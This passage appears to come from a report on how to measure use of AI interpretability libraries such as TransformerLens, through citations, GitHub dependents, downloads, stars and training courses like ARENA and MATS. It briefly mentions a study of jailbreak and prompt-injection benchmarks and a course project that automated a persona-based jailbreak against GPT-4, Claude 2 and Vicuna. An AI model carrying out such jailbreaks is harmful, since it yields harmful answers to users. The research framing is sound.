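The share of mentions with a link is less clear. The abstract of Druskat and colleagues' paper gives it as 20.5%, or 16 of the 78 sampled mentions, and Mockus repeats this. But Druskat and colleagues' paper also reports that 62 of the mentions had links, 55 to one target and 7 to several, which leaves 16 without any. The abstract probably gives the share without links by mistake. If so, missing links were a smaller problem in the sample than wrong ones.

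These samples are small, and the annotators sometimes disagreed. Other pipelines are more accurate. Du and colleagues used an improved one that also checked names against Wikidata, and found that only about 5% of 210 sampled mentions were false. Error rates are therefore specific to each dataset, and someone who searched for one distinctive name and read the hits could be much more accurate than any of these pipelines.

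Counts of mentions can also mislead when a dataset includes few papers from the relevant field. Ecosyste.ms' *Papers*, a public service that connects papers with the software they mention, lists 9,267 papers that mention lme4. It takes all its data from the larger of the two datasets that Druskat and colleagues checked. Few interpretability papers appear in biomedical collections, so a low count there for TransformerLens would be almost no evidence that interpretability researchers rarely use it.

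Searching the text of papers for software names also misses some uses. Schindler and colleagues found 14 cases in which authors cited software, a manual or a website but never named the software in the text. In four of them, the authors wrote something like "processing was done with" followed by a reference number. In seven, nothing in the text showed that they had used the software.

Nobody seems to have measured which tools interpretability papers use. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no such study. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review, comes close. For each work it covers, it records the model architecture, the technique, the size of the models and whether the code was open. If it had also recorded the software each team ran, it would have given a first estimate of tool use.

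### The gallery in the README

Without counts, the most direct record of research done with TransformerLens is the gallery in its README. Nanda is an author of five of the gallery's eight main entries. A June 2026 copy of the README describes version 3.0 of the library, but all eight entries date from 2023.

Papers by a tool's maker show that the tool works on real research problems, but not that other people find it useful. This is still true when a citation count includes those papers.

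The usual correction is to report the figure both with and without papers by the tool's makers. Excluding those papers reduces the gallery's eight entries to three: work on automated circuit discovery, a study of how a small model completes Python docstrings, and the "tuned lens", a way of reading predictions from a model's intermediate layers. Two of the three share an author, Stefan Heimersheim, so they are not entirely separate cases of adoption. One of the two user examples below the main entries is by Bloom, who is now a named author of the library.

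The correction can also remove outside users. Nanda has co-authored papers with many junior researchers, and an author list doesn't show who wrote the code. Wes Gurnee, for instance, is first author on one of Nanda's five entries and may well have run the experiments himself, which would make him an outside user. The three remaining entries are therefore a minimum for outside use within the gallery.

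The list's age is another problem. Someone who took it to be complete would wrongly conclude that research with TransformerLens stopped in 2023. *InTraVisTo* and *MURANO* both cite the library, and more recent teams have built on it. Probably nobody updated the page, because maintainers with little paid time have more important work to do.

An old list can also make the library look more necessary than it is now. In 2023 NNsight did not yet have its preprint, and researchers had fewer substitutes to choose from, so a project that needed TransformerLens then might do just as well with another tool today. A gallery of any date leaves out projects whose researchers tried the library, found it awkward and switched to something else.

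### Do better tools get more citations?

If researchers cite tools because they find them useful, better tools should be cited more. No one has tested this for interpretability software, but *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models and methods.

Chu and colleagues collected 31 safety benchmarks for language models, published between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and November 2024. The benchmarks concern jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material a model reads) and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). They used 382 other papers on the same topics as a control group. They measured citation density, or how heavily others cite a paper, as a stand-in for adoption.

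Benchmarks by more prominent authors had a higher citation density, and so did benchmarks whose code ran without changes (p = 0.004). Benchmarks whose code ran only after repairs had no such advantage. Scores for coding style and maintainability made no detectable difference.

The result for runnable code is consistent with some citations coming from people who ran the benchmark, since they would notice whether the code worked and would rarely care about its style. The result could also have other explanations, such as teams that put effort into making their code run also putting effort into publicity.

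Prominence is harder to interpret. Researchers may be quicker to adopt a benchmark by someone they have heard of. Or they may adopt it no more often than any other but cite it more, because they know the name and expect reviewers to know it. Chu and colleagues can't separate these possibilities, because they measure adoption by citations. TransformerLens may also have more citations than a less famous library with as many users, because its creator is one of the best-known people in interpretability.

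The study covered 31 benchmarks, so few that it could also have missed modest effects of code quality. Researchers choose a benchmark partly because others report results on it, which matters much less when they choose a library that records activations. Still, the study is the closest evidence from AI safety itself, and it gives some reason to think that citation counts reflect both whether a tool works and who made it.

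### Estimating the papers that no search finds

A researcher who has a list of citing papers and a list from a text search can use the overlap between them to estimate how many papers are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose that an index leads to 200 papers whose authors used TransformerLens, a text search leads to 150, and 100 papers are in both lists. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Together the lists contain 200 + 150 − 100 = 250 different papers. The index found 100 of the 150 papers from the text search, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of *all* the papers whose authors used the library, then the 200 papers in the index are two-thirds of the total, which is

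200 × 150 / 100 = 300

On this estimate, 50 papers are in neither list.

The calculation assumes that authors who cite the library are no more likely to name it in the text than authors who don't. This is unlikely, because careful authors tend to do both more often than careless ones.

The same lists could also come from a true total of 400 papers. Suppose half of the 200 papers that cite the library also name it (100 papers), but only a quarter of the 200 that don't cite it do (50 papers). A text search would then find 150 papers, 100 of them also in the index. The formula would still give 300, which is 100 too low. If only a tenth of the papers that don't cite the library named it, the same lists would fit a total of 700.

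The estimate is too low because the text search mostly finds papers whose authors were likely to cite the library anyway, which makes the index appear to catch a larger share of users than it does. We can't tell from the two lists how large the error is, so we can conclude only that the true number is probably more than 300.

The text search has to exclude reference lists, which an ordinary search covers, or it will also find every citing paper. In the example, it would then return 250 papers, 200 of them also in the index. The formula would give 200 × 250 / 200 = 250, and no papers would appear to be missing.

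Comparing the two lists cannot identify papers that are wrongly included in both or missing from both. Papers like *Interpreto*, which name the library only as related work, inflate both lists until somebody reads and removes them. If a team runs circuit-tracer with its default settings and mentions only circuit-tracer, its paper will be in neither list, however well the searches work.

### A sample that would give the true rate

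The available evidence lacks a sample of interpretability papers chosen without regard to the tools their authors used. A small team could collect all the interpretability papers from several conferences and arXiv over two years, add research posts from the Alignment Forum, and draw 300 at random. For each one, they would check separately whether the authors cite TransformerLens, whether they name it in the text, and whether they ran it.

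The last of these requires evidence from outside the paper. If the authors have published their code, the team can look for the library there, including as a dependency of another package. Otherwise, the team has to ask them. A neutral question, such as which software they used to record activations, is better than asking whether they used TransformerLens, which could lead them to say yes out of politeness. Authors who like the tool may also be more likely to reply, so the team should report the results with and without the replies.

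The sample would give both the share of users who cite the library and the share of citing papers that used it, two rates that are easy to confuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 120 of the 300 teams ran TransformerLens and 72 of those cited it. The first rate would be 60%, give or take about nine percentage points. If another 18 papers cited the library without using it, the second rate would be 72 out of 90, or 80%.

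With both rates, a citation count can be used to estimate how many papers ran the library. If a thorough search over the same period and the same kinds of publication found 500 citing papers, about 500 × 0.8 = 400 of them would have run it. Since 60% of the papers that run the library cite it, the total would be about 400 / 0.6 = 667 papers.

The work is tedious but manageable. Schindler and colleagues estimate that their whole annotation took 113 hours, including a pass through about 29,000 references. The team would first need to agree on written rules and have two people read each paper, because mentions are harder to judge than they look. Druskat and colleagues' annotators scored only 0.55 for agreement on the type of mention, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team would also need to calculate separate rates for SAELens and NNsight, since people who can cite a paper may do so more often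 than people who are asked to cite a web page.

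## What GitHub dependents, downloads and stars record

Researchers can use a library without citing it, but if they publish their code, it usually has to list the library to run on other people's computers. This is the main reason to count dependents, the repositories and packages that declare that they need a tool. People also quote downloads, which servers log automatically, and GitHub stars, which users give with one click. All three counts include people who do no research and leave out some who do.

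### How GitHub finds dependents

Python researchers who want others to be able to run their code usually add a text file, often called requirements.txt, listing the packages the code needs, one per line. GitHub scans repositories for these files, called manifests, and for lock files, which record the exact version of every package. It then uses them to identify which repositories depend on which others. GitHub's *About the dependency graph* defines the dependents of a repository as the other public repositories that depend on it or on packages it publishes.

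The figure therefore excludes private code, such as experiments inside Anthropic or Google DeepMind and academic projects whose teams haven't yet published their code. It also excludes projects on other hosting sites, a gap that Malviya-Thakur and colleagues call platform bias.

GitHub also looks for dependencies only in certain files. For Python, it lists requirements.txt, setup.py and the files of two package managers, Pipenv and Poetry, and warns that it may miss some packages named in a setup.py. The list does not include notebooks, which mix code with text and results, or the environment files of conda, another common installer. People do a lot of exploratory interpretability work in notebooks, and the first cell often installs TransformerLens, so a repository of notebooks can use the library throughout without declaring it in any file GitHub reads. Nanda's case for the library rests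 partly on newcomers who start with a small model in an online notebook, and GitHub's count of dependents would omit many of them even if they published their work.

GitHub's *Troubleshooting the dependency graph* explains that the graph also leaves out files copied from another project and skips manifests in folders with names such as "vendor" or "third-party", where programmers keep other people's code. A team that copies TransformerLens into its own repository to modify it may depend on the library more than most users do, but the team won't appear among the dependents.

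Dependent counts can also overstate current research use, because a repository remains a dependent after its author abandons the project, and exercises from a course such as ARENA count the same as research. Some projects also declare packages they don't use. One common command writes every package installed on a computer into requirements.txt, so a project on an unrelated subject can declare TransformerLens because its author once tried the library.

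The count is also inexact. GitHub's *Exploring the dependencies of a repository* warns that dependent counts are approximate and may not match the list on the same page. Bifolco, Nocera and colleagues (2024), in *On the Accuracy of GitHub's Dependency Graph*, tested the lists on 338 active Python projects with at least 100 stars each. For every package that GitHub showed as a dependency of a project, they checked whether the package's own page listed the project as a dependent. The two pages should agree, but they didn't for 2,312 of 14,901 links (15.5%). Either page could be wrong in these cases, but if the project did depend on the package, the list of dependents was missing an entry. The data are from April 2023, and GitHub has changed its methods since.

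### Tools underneath other tools

A repository that needs TransformerLens only because it uses circuit-tracer is an indirect dependent of TransformerLens. Google's deps.dev, which maps dependencies between packages, treats direct dependents as a measure of a package's visibility and popularity, and indirect dependents as a measure of how critical it is. A package with few direct dependents can have many indirect ones if those few are popular.

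However, deps.dev counts only packages, and most research teams never package the code for their papers. Its figure for TransformerLens would therefore exclude nearly all the research that uses the library, as well as coursework.

SAELens is harder to classify than circuit-tracer. Requirements can change between releases, so anyone counting SAELens projects as indirect dependents of TransformerLens has to check which release each project installed and what that release required. If a release requires TransformerLens, everyone who installs it also gets TransformerLens, including people who load their models another way and never run TransformerLens.

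It is unclear how many indirect dependents GitHub already counts. GitHub's *How the dependency graph recognizes dependencies* states that the basic scan finds indirect dependencies only if a manifest or lock file lists them, but its troubleshooting page states that the graph generally includes them even without a lock file. In April 2026, GitHub also introduced more complete dependency trees for Python (*Dependabot-based dependency graphs for Python*, 2026). If GitHub uses these trees to count dependents, TransformerLens could have gained many dependents that month even if it had no new users.

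An invented example shows how much a count of declared requirements can differ from research use. Suppose the following repositories are the only ones that matter, and everyone who uses circuit-tracer keeps the default settings.

| Repositories | Number | Declare TransformerLens? | Research that runs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course exercises | 40 | Yes | No |
| Research code that declares TransformerLens | 60 | Yes | Yes |
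| Research code that declares only circuit-tracer | 60 | No | Yes |
| Research notebooks that install it in a cell | 50 | No | Yes |

The dependents figure is 40 + 60 = 100, but 60 + 60 + 50 = 170 research projects used the library. The figure is 70 too low, even though it includes 40 repositories that aren't research.

If GitHub started to include indirect dependents, the figure would rise to 160. This is much closer to 170, but partly by luck, because the 40 exercises nearly offset the 50 missing notebooks. A figure of 100 could equally come from 90 exercises and 10 research projects, with no hidden users. A reader can't tell from the total alone whether it is far too low or ten times too high.

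### Downloads

Most people install Python packages from PyPI, the Python Package Index. When the installer requests a file, the server logs the request. A download figure counts these requests, so one person can account for hundreds of them or none.

Download counts depend heavily on where people run a package. An installer usually keeps a copy of each file, so reinstalling a package on the same laptop may not add a download from PyPI. An online notebook typically starts on a fresh machine each time and has to download the package again. In an invented example, a student who opens a course notebook on 30 different days could produce 30 downloads, while a researcher who works on one machine for a year produces one or two. Downloads therefore heavily overrepresent the notebook users who are missing from GitHub's count of dependents.

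Automated tests add more downloads. A project that tests every change on four versions of Python can download TransformerLens four times per change, even if nobody is using the project for research. Mirrors, which are copies of PyPI that organisations maintain, download new releases whether or not anyone wants them. A package with frequent small releases therefore gets more of this traffic than one with two releases a year. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues warn that mirrors, tests and indirect installations can dominate the total. Analysts can remove known mirrors by the name of the program that made the request, but automated tests are harder to separate because they mostly use the same installer as people.

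Mirrors can also make the figure too low. A company that runs its own mirror may download a package once and supply hundreds of employees from that copy. PyPI doesn't count installs of the library straight from GitHub either.

Download counts include indirect users, because installing circuit-tracer normally installs TransformerLens as well. Adding the two tools' downloads together to estimate how many people use either would therefore count some people twice.

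### Stars

Starring a repository lets a user find it again later and, as GitHub puts it, shows appreciation to the maintainer. The user doesn't have to install anything. Many of GitHub's rankings depend on stars, and GitHub uses them to choose which popular repositories to show, so a tool with many stars will tend to attract more.

SAELens's star count includes people who meant to try the library but never did, and people who stopped using it years ago without removing their star. It omits people who install the library while following a tutorial and never visit its repository.

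None of the three figures measures use of Neuronpedia well. A researcher who looks up a feature in a browser downloads no package, declares no dependency and has no reason to visit the code repository. Stars also can't reflect use from before Lin made the code public. Records of visits and searches would measure use better, but only the site's operators have them, and many visitors are presumably just curious.

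### How large the figures are for alignment tools

The best available figure for any of these tools still comes from Ali, who said in support of Meyer's funding request that more than 500 public repositories relied on TransformerLens. Counts with a stated date for SAELens, NNsight and Neuronpedia are hard to find except on sites that collect GitHub statistics, whose figures differ and include some old star counts. A figure copied from GitHub or PyPI on a stated day is much more useful.

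TransformerLens's 500 dependents are a lot for a specialised tool. In Bifolco and colleagues' sample of 338 Python projects, 192 had dependents, with a median of 48. The mean was about 1,600, because a few projects had tens of thousands. Mockus counts 573 for napari, an image viewer popular in biology, which places it among the more heavily reused scientific software in his data. These comparisons are rough, since the counts come from different years and methods, but they suggest that TransformerLens has spread about as widely as a well-known tool in a much larger field. They don't show how many of its 500 dependents are research projects.

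### Whether stars or citations can replace dependents

If the three measures rose and fell together, it would hardly matter which one a funder used. Mockus tested whether they do on 18,247 repositories that an AI classifier and subsequent curation had identified as scientific. For each repository, he counted how many projects in his copy of the world's public code directly depend on it.

Only 2,025 of the repositories (11%) had any dependents. Among these, the rank correlation between dependents and stars was 0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both figures rank the repositories in the same order. If the two figures follow roughly bell-shaped distributions after suitable rescaling, then in a random pair of these repositories, the one with more stars will also have more dependents about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

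The numbers of stars and dependents can differ much more for individual projects. CIRCL, a cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare, had 150 stars and 9,459 dependents. TensorFlow.js, which runs machine-learning models in a web browser, had 25,422 stars and only 790 dependents.

The correlation between dependents and citations is weaker, at 0.05 or 0.13 depending on how Mockus matched repositories to papers. Both estimates are positive, and the 95% interval around the lower one, −0.11 to 0.20, includes 0.13, so Mockus overstates the difference when he calls the result so fragile that even its sign depends on the method. He later adds links from a larger collection of software mentions, which raises the number of repositories behind the lower estimate from 137 to 441 and the correlation to 0.14. He concludes that the first sample was too small to detect the relation.

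For repositories with a paper in the *Journal of Open Source Software*, the correlation was 0.35. The journal reviews software and links each paper directly to its code, so matching them requires no guesswork. The result suggests that bad matching hides part of the relation for other repositories, though software with a paper in that journal may also differ from the rest. TransformerLens has no paper of its own, so matching its dependents to its citations would be especially difficult.

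These results apply to alignment tools only loosely. Mockus counted dependents of every kind, and most projects that need a cryptography library are probably not scientific. His sample also mixes libraries from many fields, whereas SAELens and NNsight have similar audiences, and stars could be a better or worse guide to reuse when comparing such tools. The 0.36 is a good reason not to infer the number of dependents from stars, but we can't use it to estimate how wrong the inference would be in this field. Mockus also counted only direct dependents, so the study gives no estimate of how much use of TransformerLens comes through circuit-tracer.

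### Central packages that papers hardly mention

*Biomedical open source software* (Brown, Druskat and colleagues, 2024) traces indirect dependence. It starts with software mentions from 2.4 million biomedical papers, then looks up the packages each mentioned package requires, the packages those require, and so on. The result is a network of papers and packages from PyPI and two R package collections.

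They scored each package by its Katz centrality, which in its general form is

score of a package = β + α × (sum of the scores of everything that points to it)

Here β is a fixed starting amount, and α is small enough that influence fades with each step. Papers link to the packages they mention, and packages link to those they require. A package that no paper mentions can therefore score highly if a popular package requires it.

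On PyPI, 14% of the packages in the network had no mentions in papers and were included only because other packages required them. vctrs and withr had two mentions each and isoband had none, but all three ranked in the top 1% for centrality. tifffile, which had four mentions and one developer, ranked in the top 6%. A funder who read only the papers would have had little reason to support any of these packages.

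A package can also score highly even if many people who install it never run it. The scores of isoband, vctrs and withr are identical, probably because all three inherit them from ggplot2, a plotting package with 14,441 mentions. ggplot2 needs isoband to draw contour lines, so most people who use ggplot2 for a bar chart or scatter plot install isoband but never run it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a declared requirement may differ from what a given paper used.

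The list of hidden packages also depends on how the papers are weighted. When the team weighted each paper by its citations, all 12 low-mention packages from the unweighted network dropped off the list. One of the replacements was zscore, which shares its name with a common statistic, so some of its mentions may not refer to the software. The team found errors of this kind in the data, which linked mentions of "tophat" to a Python package for mobile apps even though over 99% of them referred to an unrelated genetics program.

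The study covers biomedicine, and its method would work poorly for interpretability. It starts from packages that papers name and doesn't look at the code researchers write for a particular paper, which is where an interpretability team would load TransformerLens. The danger of judging a lower-level tool, such as TransformerLens, by how often papers name it still applies. But, as with isoband, some people who install TransformerLens with another tool will never run it.

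### What coding agents may do to the counts

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and publish code with limited supervision. Mockus reports a census he carried out with Khosravani on more than 180 million repositories. It found over 320,000 agent commits (saved sets of changes) a month by April 2026. In projects that had adopted agents, the agents' share of commits, excluding those by conventional bots, rose from 1.6% to 6.7% in one quarter.

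Mockus found agent activity in 58 of his 18,247 scientific repositories, or 0.3%. This is probably too low, because an agent's commit can look like a human's. In the census, a search for known bot accounts found only 3.3% of the commits that a combination of methods attributed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Mockus used several methods for the scientific repositories too, but he warns that they still miss some activity.

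Nobody has yet shown that agents inflate dependents, downloads or stars. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues only predict that they will, and suggest reporting named adopters and the number of dependent projects alongside downloads. Mockus leaves what happens to a project's reuse after it adopts agents for later study, because the projects he could date had a median of only 1.4 years of follow-up.

The prediction is plausible, at least for downloads. An agent often works in a temporary environment that starts empty, so a researcher who has agents try 50 versions of an experiment could cause 50 downloads of TransformerLens in an afternoon. (The number is invented.) If the agents publish each version as a repository with its own requirements.txt, dependents could also rise by 50. Stars would probably change less unless somebody deliberately inflated them, since an agent doesn't need to star a repository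 to use it.

In this example the use is real, because the project did run TransformerLens, but the new figures don't represent 50 more researchers or 50 more projects. Agents could also lower the counts if they find it easier to write the necessary PyTorch code themselves than to install a library. A trend that includes 2025 and 2026 is therefore harder to interpret than one that stops earlier, and it is uncertain whether agents have raised or lowered the counts overall.

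### An audit of the dependents

A small team could estimate what share of TransformerLens's dependents are research projects by checking a random sample of them. GitHub has no API for the list, so the team would have to copy it from the web pages, which free software such as *github-dependents-info* (available on PyPI) can do. They should save the whole list with its date, because repositories are added and removed over time.

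Suppose the list has 500 entries and the team draws 200. For each, they would check whether the author declared TransformerLens as a dependency or it appears only in a lock file because another package needs it. They would then search the code for a line that imports the library. This would catch projects that declare TransformerLens but never import it, though not every import runs.

Next they would decide what the repository is for, using written rules and two independent readers, as in the sample of papers. For example, a repository might count as research if it accompanies a paper or a research post, or if it states a question and contains results that go beyond a course exercise. Software tools and copies of the same course material should each have their own category.

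If 70 of the 200 were research that uses the library (another invented number), the share would be 35%, give or take about five percentage points, and the full list would contain about 150 to 200 research repositories. If the team couldn't classify a further 20, they should report that the share in the sample could be as high as 45%, instead of leaving those cases out.

The same team could then search GitHub's public code for the line that imports TransformerLens and remove every repository already on the list. The remaining repositories would contain many of the notebooks that install the library in a cell. Searching for circuit-tracer in the same way would find some of the indirect users, though the team would have to read each project's settings to see whether it ran on TransformerLens or NNsight. The team would have to ask companies about their private code.

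## What use in ARENA and MATS shows

A code audit can show that a project uses TransformerLens, but not how its author came to use it. Many people learn the library on a course, and course organisers know who their students are, so they could follow them from the first exercise to a published paper. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week course in London that teaches machine learning for AI safety work. MATS gives each participant, or scholar, a mentor and a research project. ARENA therefore mainly provides evidence of exposure to tools, while MATS mainly provides evidence of their use in research.

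### Where TransformerLens comes into the course

Since 2024, ARENA has had five one-week parts: an optional introduction to neural networks; transformers and interpretability; reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it); evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do); and a capstone project of the participant's choice. Interpretability fills one of the four taught weeks, down from 8 of 24 taught days in 2023. *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall's report on the 2023 course, recommended a more balanced curriculum.

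The free online version contains more than any class could finish in five weeks. In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, a learner's log on a company blog, Kaieda (2026) lists 33 sets of exercises, 12 of them on interpretability. According to McDougall's *How ARENA course material gets made*, the introduction to mechanistic interpretability is also an introduction to TransformerLens, while a set on function vectors introduces NNsight. Kaieda reports that another set uses SAELens. Some of the remaining sets probably use TransformerLens too, because they repeat older experiments on small language models, such as one on how GPT-2 small identifies who receives something in a sentence.

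The introduction to TransformerLens is only one of the 33 exercise sets, but most students of interpretability will do it. It is one of two interpretability sets that the course's README lists as compulsory, though Kaieda suspects the README is out of date. *Unit 2* of BlueDot's version of the course also lists it as a main resource and makes the sets on particular circuits optional.

The list of topics doesn't show how much of the material each person completed. In 2026, some participants reported that they and others got through only about half of the interpretability material in the week. So a participant may have attended the TransformerLens day without finishing the exercises.

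The course may also make people less dependent on TransformerLens. Students build a transformer from scratch before they are introduced to the library, and someone who can do that can probably also write code to record the model's activations. In the summer 2026 course, participants' average confidence that they could build a simple transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10.

### Five cohorts and their surveys

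ARENA publishes an impact report on each course. The reports on ARENA 4.0 through 8.0 cover 143 participants.

| Course | Dates | Participants | Favourite part was interpretability | Confirmed full-time safety jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Sept–Oct 2024 | 33 | Not reported | 4 |
| 5.0 | Apr–May 2025 | 28 | 8 | 8 |
| 6.0 | Sept–Oct 2025 | 27 | 8 | 4 |
| 7.0 | Jan–Feb 2026 | 29 | 15 | None reported |
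| 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 26 | 9 | 6 |

The job figures are weak evidence of the course's effect, and weaker evidence of the effect of any tool it teaches. Most of the eight people with jobs at the end of ARENA 5.0, and all six at the end of ARENA 8.0, already had their offers when they arrived. The ARENA 8.0 report, however, credits the course with starting the hiring process for two participants. None of the reports gives the number of jobs in interpretability.

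ARENA surveyed participants at the start of each course and again on the last day. In the four most recent cohorts, average confidence in finding circuits rose from about 4 out of 10 to about 8 or 9. These are self-ratings at the end of an intensive month, and they measure confidence in a skill rather than use of any software. No report includes data on which tools participants later used, and a survey on the last day could at most have covered what they planned to use. The closest evidence is a comment from an ARENA 4.0 participant, who said they now knew "where to start and what libraries to use" for a project idea but didn't name the libraries.

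In its surveys, ARENA asks participants how long they would have needed to learn the week's interpretability material on their own. The averages for the five cohorts were 3.7, 3.1, 3.5, 3.2 and 2.4 weeks. But the ARENA 4.0 report explains that the question assumes access to ARENA's materials, so participants are imagining that they still have TransformerLens and the exercises written for it, but no lectures, teaching assistants or programming partners. The answers are therefore estimates of how much the teaching helped. To estimate how much the library helped, ARENA would need to ask about a student who has the same teachers but does the exercises in plain PyTorch.

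In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact ARENA participants after about six months and ask whether the skills they had learned were useful in their current positions. The five later reports contain no results of this kind. Kaieda mentions an ARENA alumni page with examples of people's careers, including jobs at Google DeepMind and places at MATS, but such a page can't show what software they used there.

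### What participants did in their projects

Participants first choose their own tools in their capstones. A list of the software they used there would be an easy way to measure which tools they use soon after being introduced to them, but the reports don't include one. The ARENA 4.0 report links to two projects and says that many capstones had the potential to be published. The ARENA 8.0 report doesn't describe any capstones.

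O'Rourke and McDougall give more detail about 2023, when they picked out four projects that had impressed them:

- One team studied why a network trained to solve mazes pursued the wrong goal.
- Another traced how information moves through a language model on long prompts.
- A third looked for directions in GPT-2 XL's activations that correspond to truth.
- The fourth automated an attack in which a model takes on a persona and then gives harmful answers, and tested it on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B.

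TransformerLens would have suited the second and third of these, but not the attack on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose internals outsiders can't see, or the work on the maze network, which isn't a language model. So even in the year when interpretability took up a third of the teaching, the library was a natural choice for perhaps half of the projects the organisers singled out. Four projects chosen for their quality are not a representative sample, and the right way to settle the question is to read the code of all the capstones.

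Kaieda's log shows that the course can lead to research that doesn't appear in the usual counts. After the introductory sets, Kaieda began experiments of a kind the exercises don't cover, including one on why GPT-2 keeps working when part of it is removed, and planned to publish them as blog posts, which citation indexes would miss. Kaieda had also installed the course's packages from its requirements file, and found that SAELens was missing although the file lists it. Counting dependencies from a copy of that file would therefore have included a library that wasn't on the computer.

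### The additions of 2026

Shortly after ARENA 7.0, the organisers completed what they call the biggest ever expansion of the material. *New ARENA material* (McDougall, 2026) describes eight new exercise sets but lists only seven topics. Five of the sets form a chapter on alignment science, which covers topics such as why training a model on a narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, and how to build AI agents that test other models for misconduct. The others, in the interpretability chapter, cover linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property, such as truth, from activations), activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and attribution graphs (the feature circuits that circuit-tracer finds). Probes had been a listed topic since at least 2024, so only the exercises on them are new.

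The additions make TransformerLens a smaller part of a larger course. McDougall recommends that students build a transformer before starting any of the new sets. The introduction to mechanistic interpretability, which teaches TransformerLens, is "very useful groundwork" for some of the sets but not required. A student can now go from building a transformer to studying misaligned models without using TransformerLens. In the new chapter, students fine-tune models, resample parts of a model's reasoning, and use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations library. The ARENA 6.0 report had already called Inspect the industry standard in its area.

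Attribution graphs may indirectly increase the use of TransformerLens. Students first write all the code for a graph themselves, including the functions that attach to the model and the step that removes unimportant connections. They then learn circuit-tracer, which runs on TransformerLens by default. McDougall says the value of circuit-tracer at this point is that it makes particular experiments easier to run. His students could do some of the same work with their own code, though probably more slowly.

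TransformerLens was still on the list of topics for ARENA 8.0. But the interpretability week had not been extended, and several participants found its pace more intense than in other weeks. One asked whether the course should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because the industry's priorities were shifting. Interpretability was still the most popular part of the course, with 9 votes out of 26. Anyone who uses ARENA as an indicator should therefore treat the 2024 cohorts and those from mid-2026 onward separately, because the mixture of tools taught has changed.

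ARENA used to recommend doing the exercises without an AI coding assistant, but McDougall now leans towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster. A student who does so may finish the TransformerLens exercises having written little of the code. Language models also make it easier to learn a different library later, so which library a student learns first may matter less than it used to.

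### What is known about MATS

MATS scholars do original research, so their work ought to be better evidence of use than exercises are. The share of scholars who have published, which is the figure a research programme most naturally reports, doesn't provide that evidence. Scholars work on many subjects besides interpretability (two of them gave guest talks in ARENA's reinforcement learning weeks), and research on those subjects may not need TransformerLens. The share also counts people, not papers. If three scholars write one paper together, all three have published, but only one project could have depended on a tool.

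It is unclear whether anyone has counted the MATS papers that name TransformerLens or SAELens. This would be easier than searching the whole field, because someone could start from the programme's list of papers, but they would still have to check the code behind each one.

The available evidence is mostly about teaching within the programme. O'Rourke and McDougall report that Neel Nanda's MATS scholars used ARENA's material extensively during their training phase in 2023, and that 6 of the 15 ranked it among their three most helpful resources. Nanda wrote TransformerLens, so his scholars had more reason than almost anyone to learn it. The ranking shows that ARENA's exercises helped a good part of the group, but nobody asked the scholars how their projects would have gone with other software.

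MATS scholars also wrote teaching material. In the winter 2022 cohort, Stefan Heimersheim, who posts as StefanHex, wrote a tutorial that he said would prepare readers for practical research on transformers in a weekend. Its notebook installed TransformerLens directly from GitHub, so PyPI's download counts and GitHub's list of dependents would not have included its readers. Heimersheim also worked on two of the projects in TransformerLens's gallery, so he both used the library and helped recruit other users.

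### Trainees who build the tools

Tools influence courses, courses influence researchers, and researchers produce papers, but influence also runs in the other direction, and the same people are involved at several of these stages.

Bloom began SAELens at MATS, and two of Anthropic's fellows led the work on circuit-tracer. MATS scholars also helped create SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. Training programmes produce these tools as much as they use them. A funder who found that MATS scholars often use SAELens could conclude that the programme depends on the tool, but could equally conclude that the tool depended on the programme.

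ARENA and TransformerLens have a similar relationship. O'Rourke and McDougall say that much of the course's interpretability chapter was based on Nanda's free material, and the TransformerLens README now lists ARENA's introduction as the first of its two key tutorials. It makes sense for the course to teach a library that newcomers can install and find help with, and the library becomes a safer choice for newcomers because so many of them have taken the course. This makes it hard to tell how much of any rise in users is due to the course and how much to the library.

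The courses have also produced tool builders. The first ARENA had only five full-time participants. In a comment on the 2023 report, McDougall lists what they did afterwards, which includes joining MATS and building a community around open-source interpretability tools. Bloom later advised ARENA participants on their capstones and spoke at two of the courses. ARENA's sparse autoencoder exercises also reached a wider public. *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders* explains that their author released them separately after talking to Nanda and others in MATS.

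A count of research that used a tool should separate trainees who built it, trainees whose mentor built it, and trainees with no connection to its makers. The last group is the most informative about how useful the tool is to other people. A scholar whose mentor wrote TransformerLens may choose it because the mentor can answer questions about it within minutes, an advantage that a stranger who downloads the library doesn't have.

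### From being taught to depending on the tool

If people taught TransformerLens later published more interpretability research than others, that would be weak evidence that they needed the library, because the programmes are highly selective. ARENA 8.0 received 571 applications, and 26 people finished the course. Applicants took a coding test and an interview, and ARENA looked for people with technical ability who were likely to work in AI safety. The 28 participants in ARENA 5.0 included 8 alignment researchers and 4 people who had already published AI safety work. Even without the course, many of these people would have done research and some would have learned TransformerLens. When O'Rourke and McDougall asked participants in 2023 what they had hoped to learn, the answers included "Mechanistic Interpretability Tools: Probing, TransformerLens", so some wanted to learn the library before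 the course taught it.

By ARENA's counts, 22 of the people it selected for the 5.0, 7.0 and 8.0 courses couldn't attend because of visas, availability or other circumstances. They form a natural comparison group, since they had passed the same test and interview as the people who came. If few of them went on to use TransformerLens while many participants did, the course probably led more people to use it. The group is small and some of its members may have attended later, so only a large effect would be visible. This comparison wouldn't show whether the library improved anyone's research.

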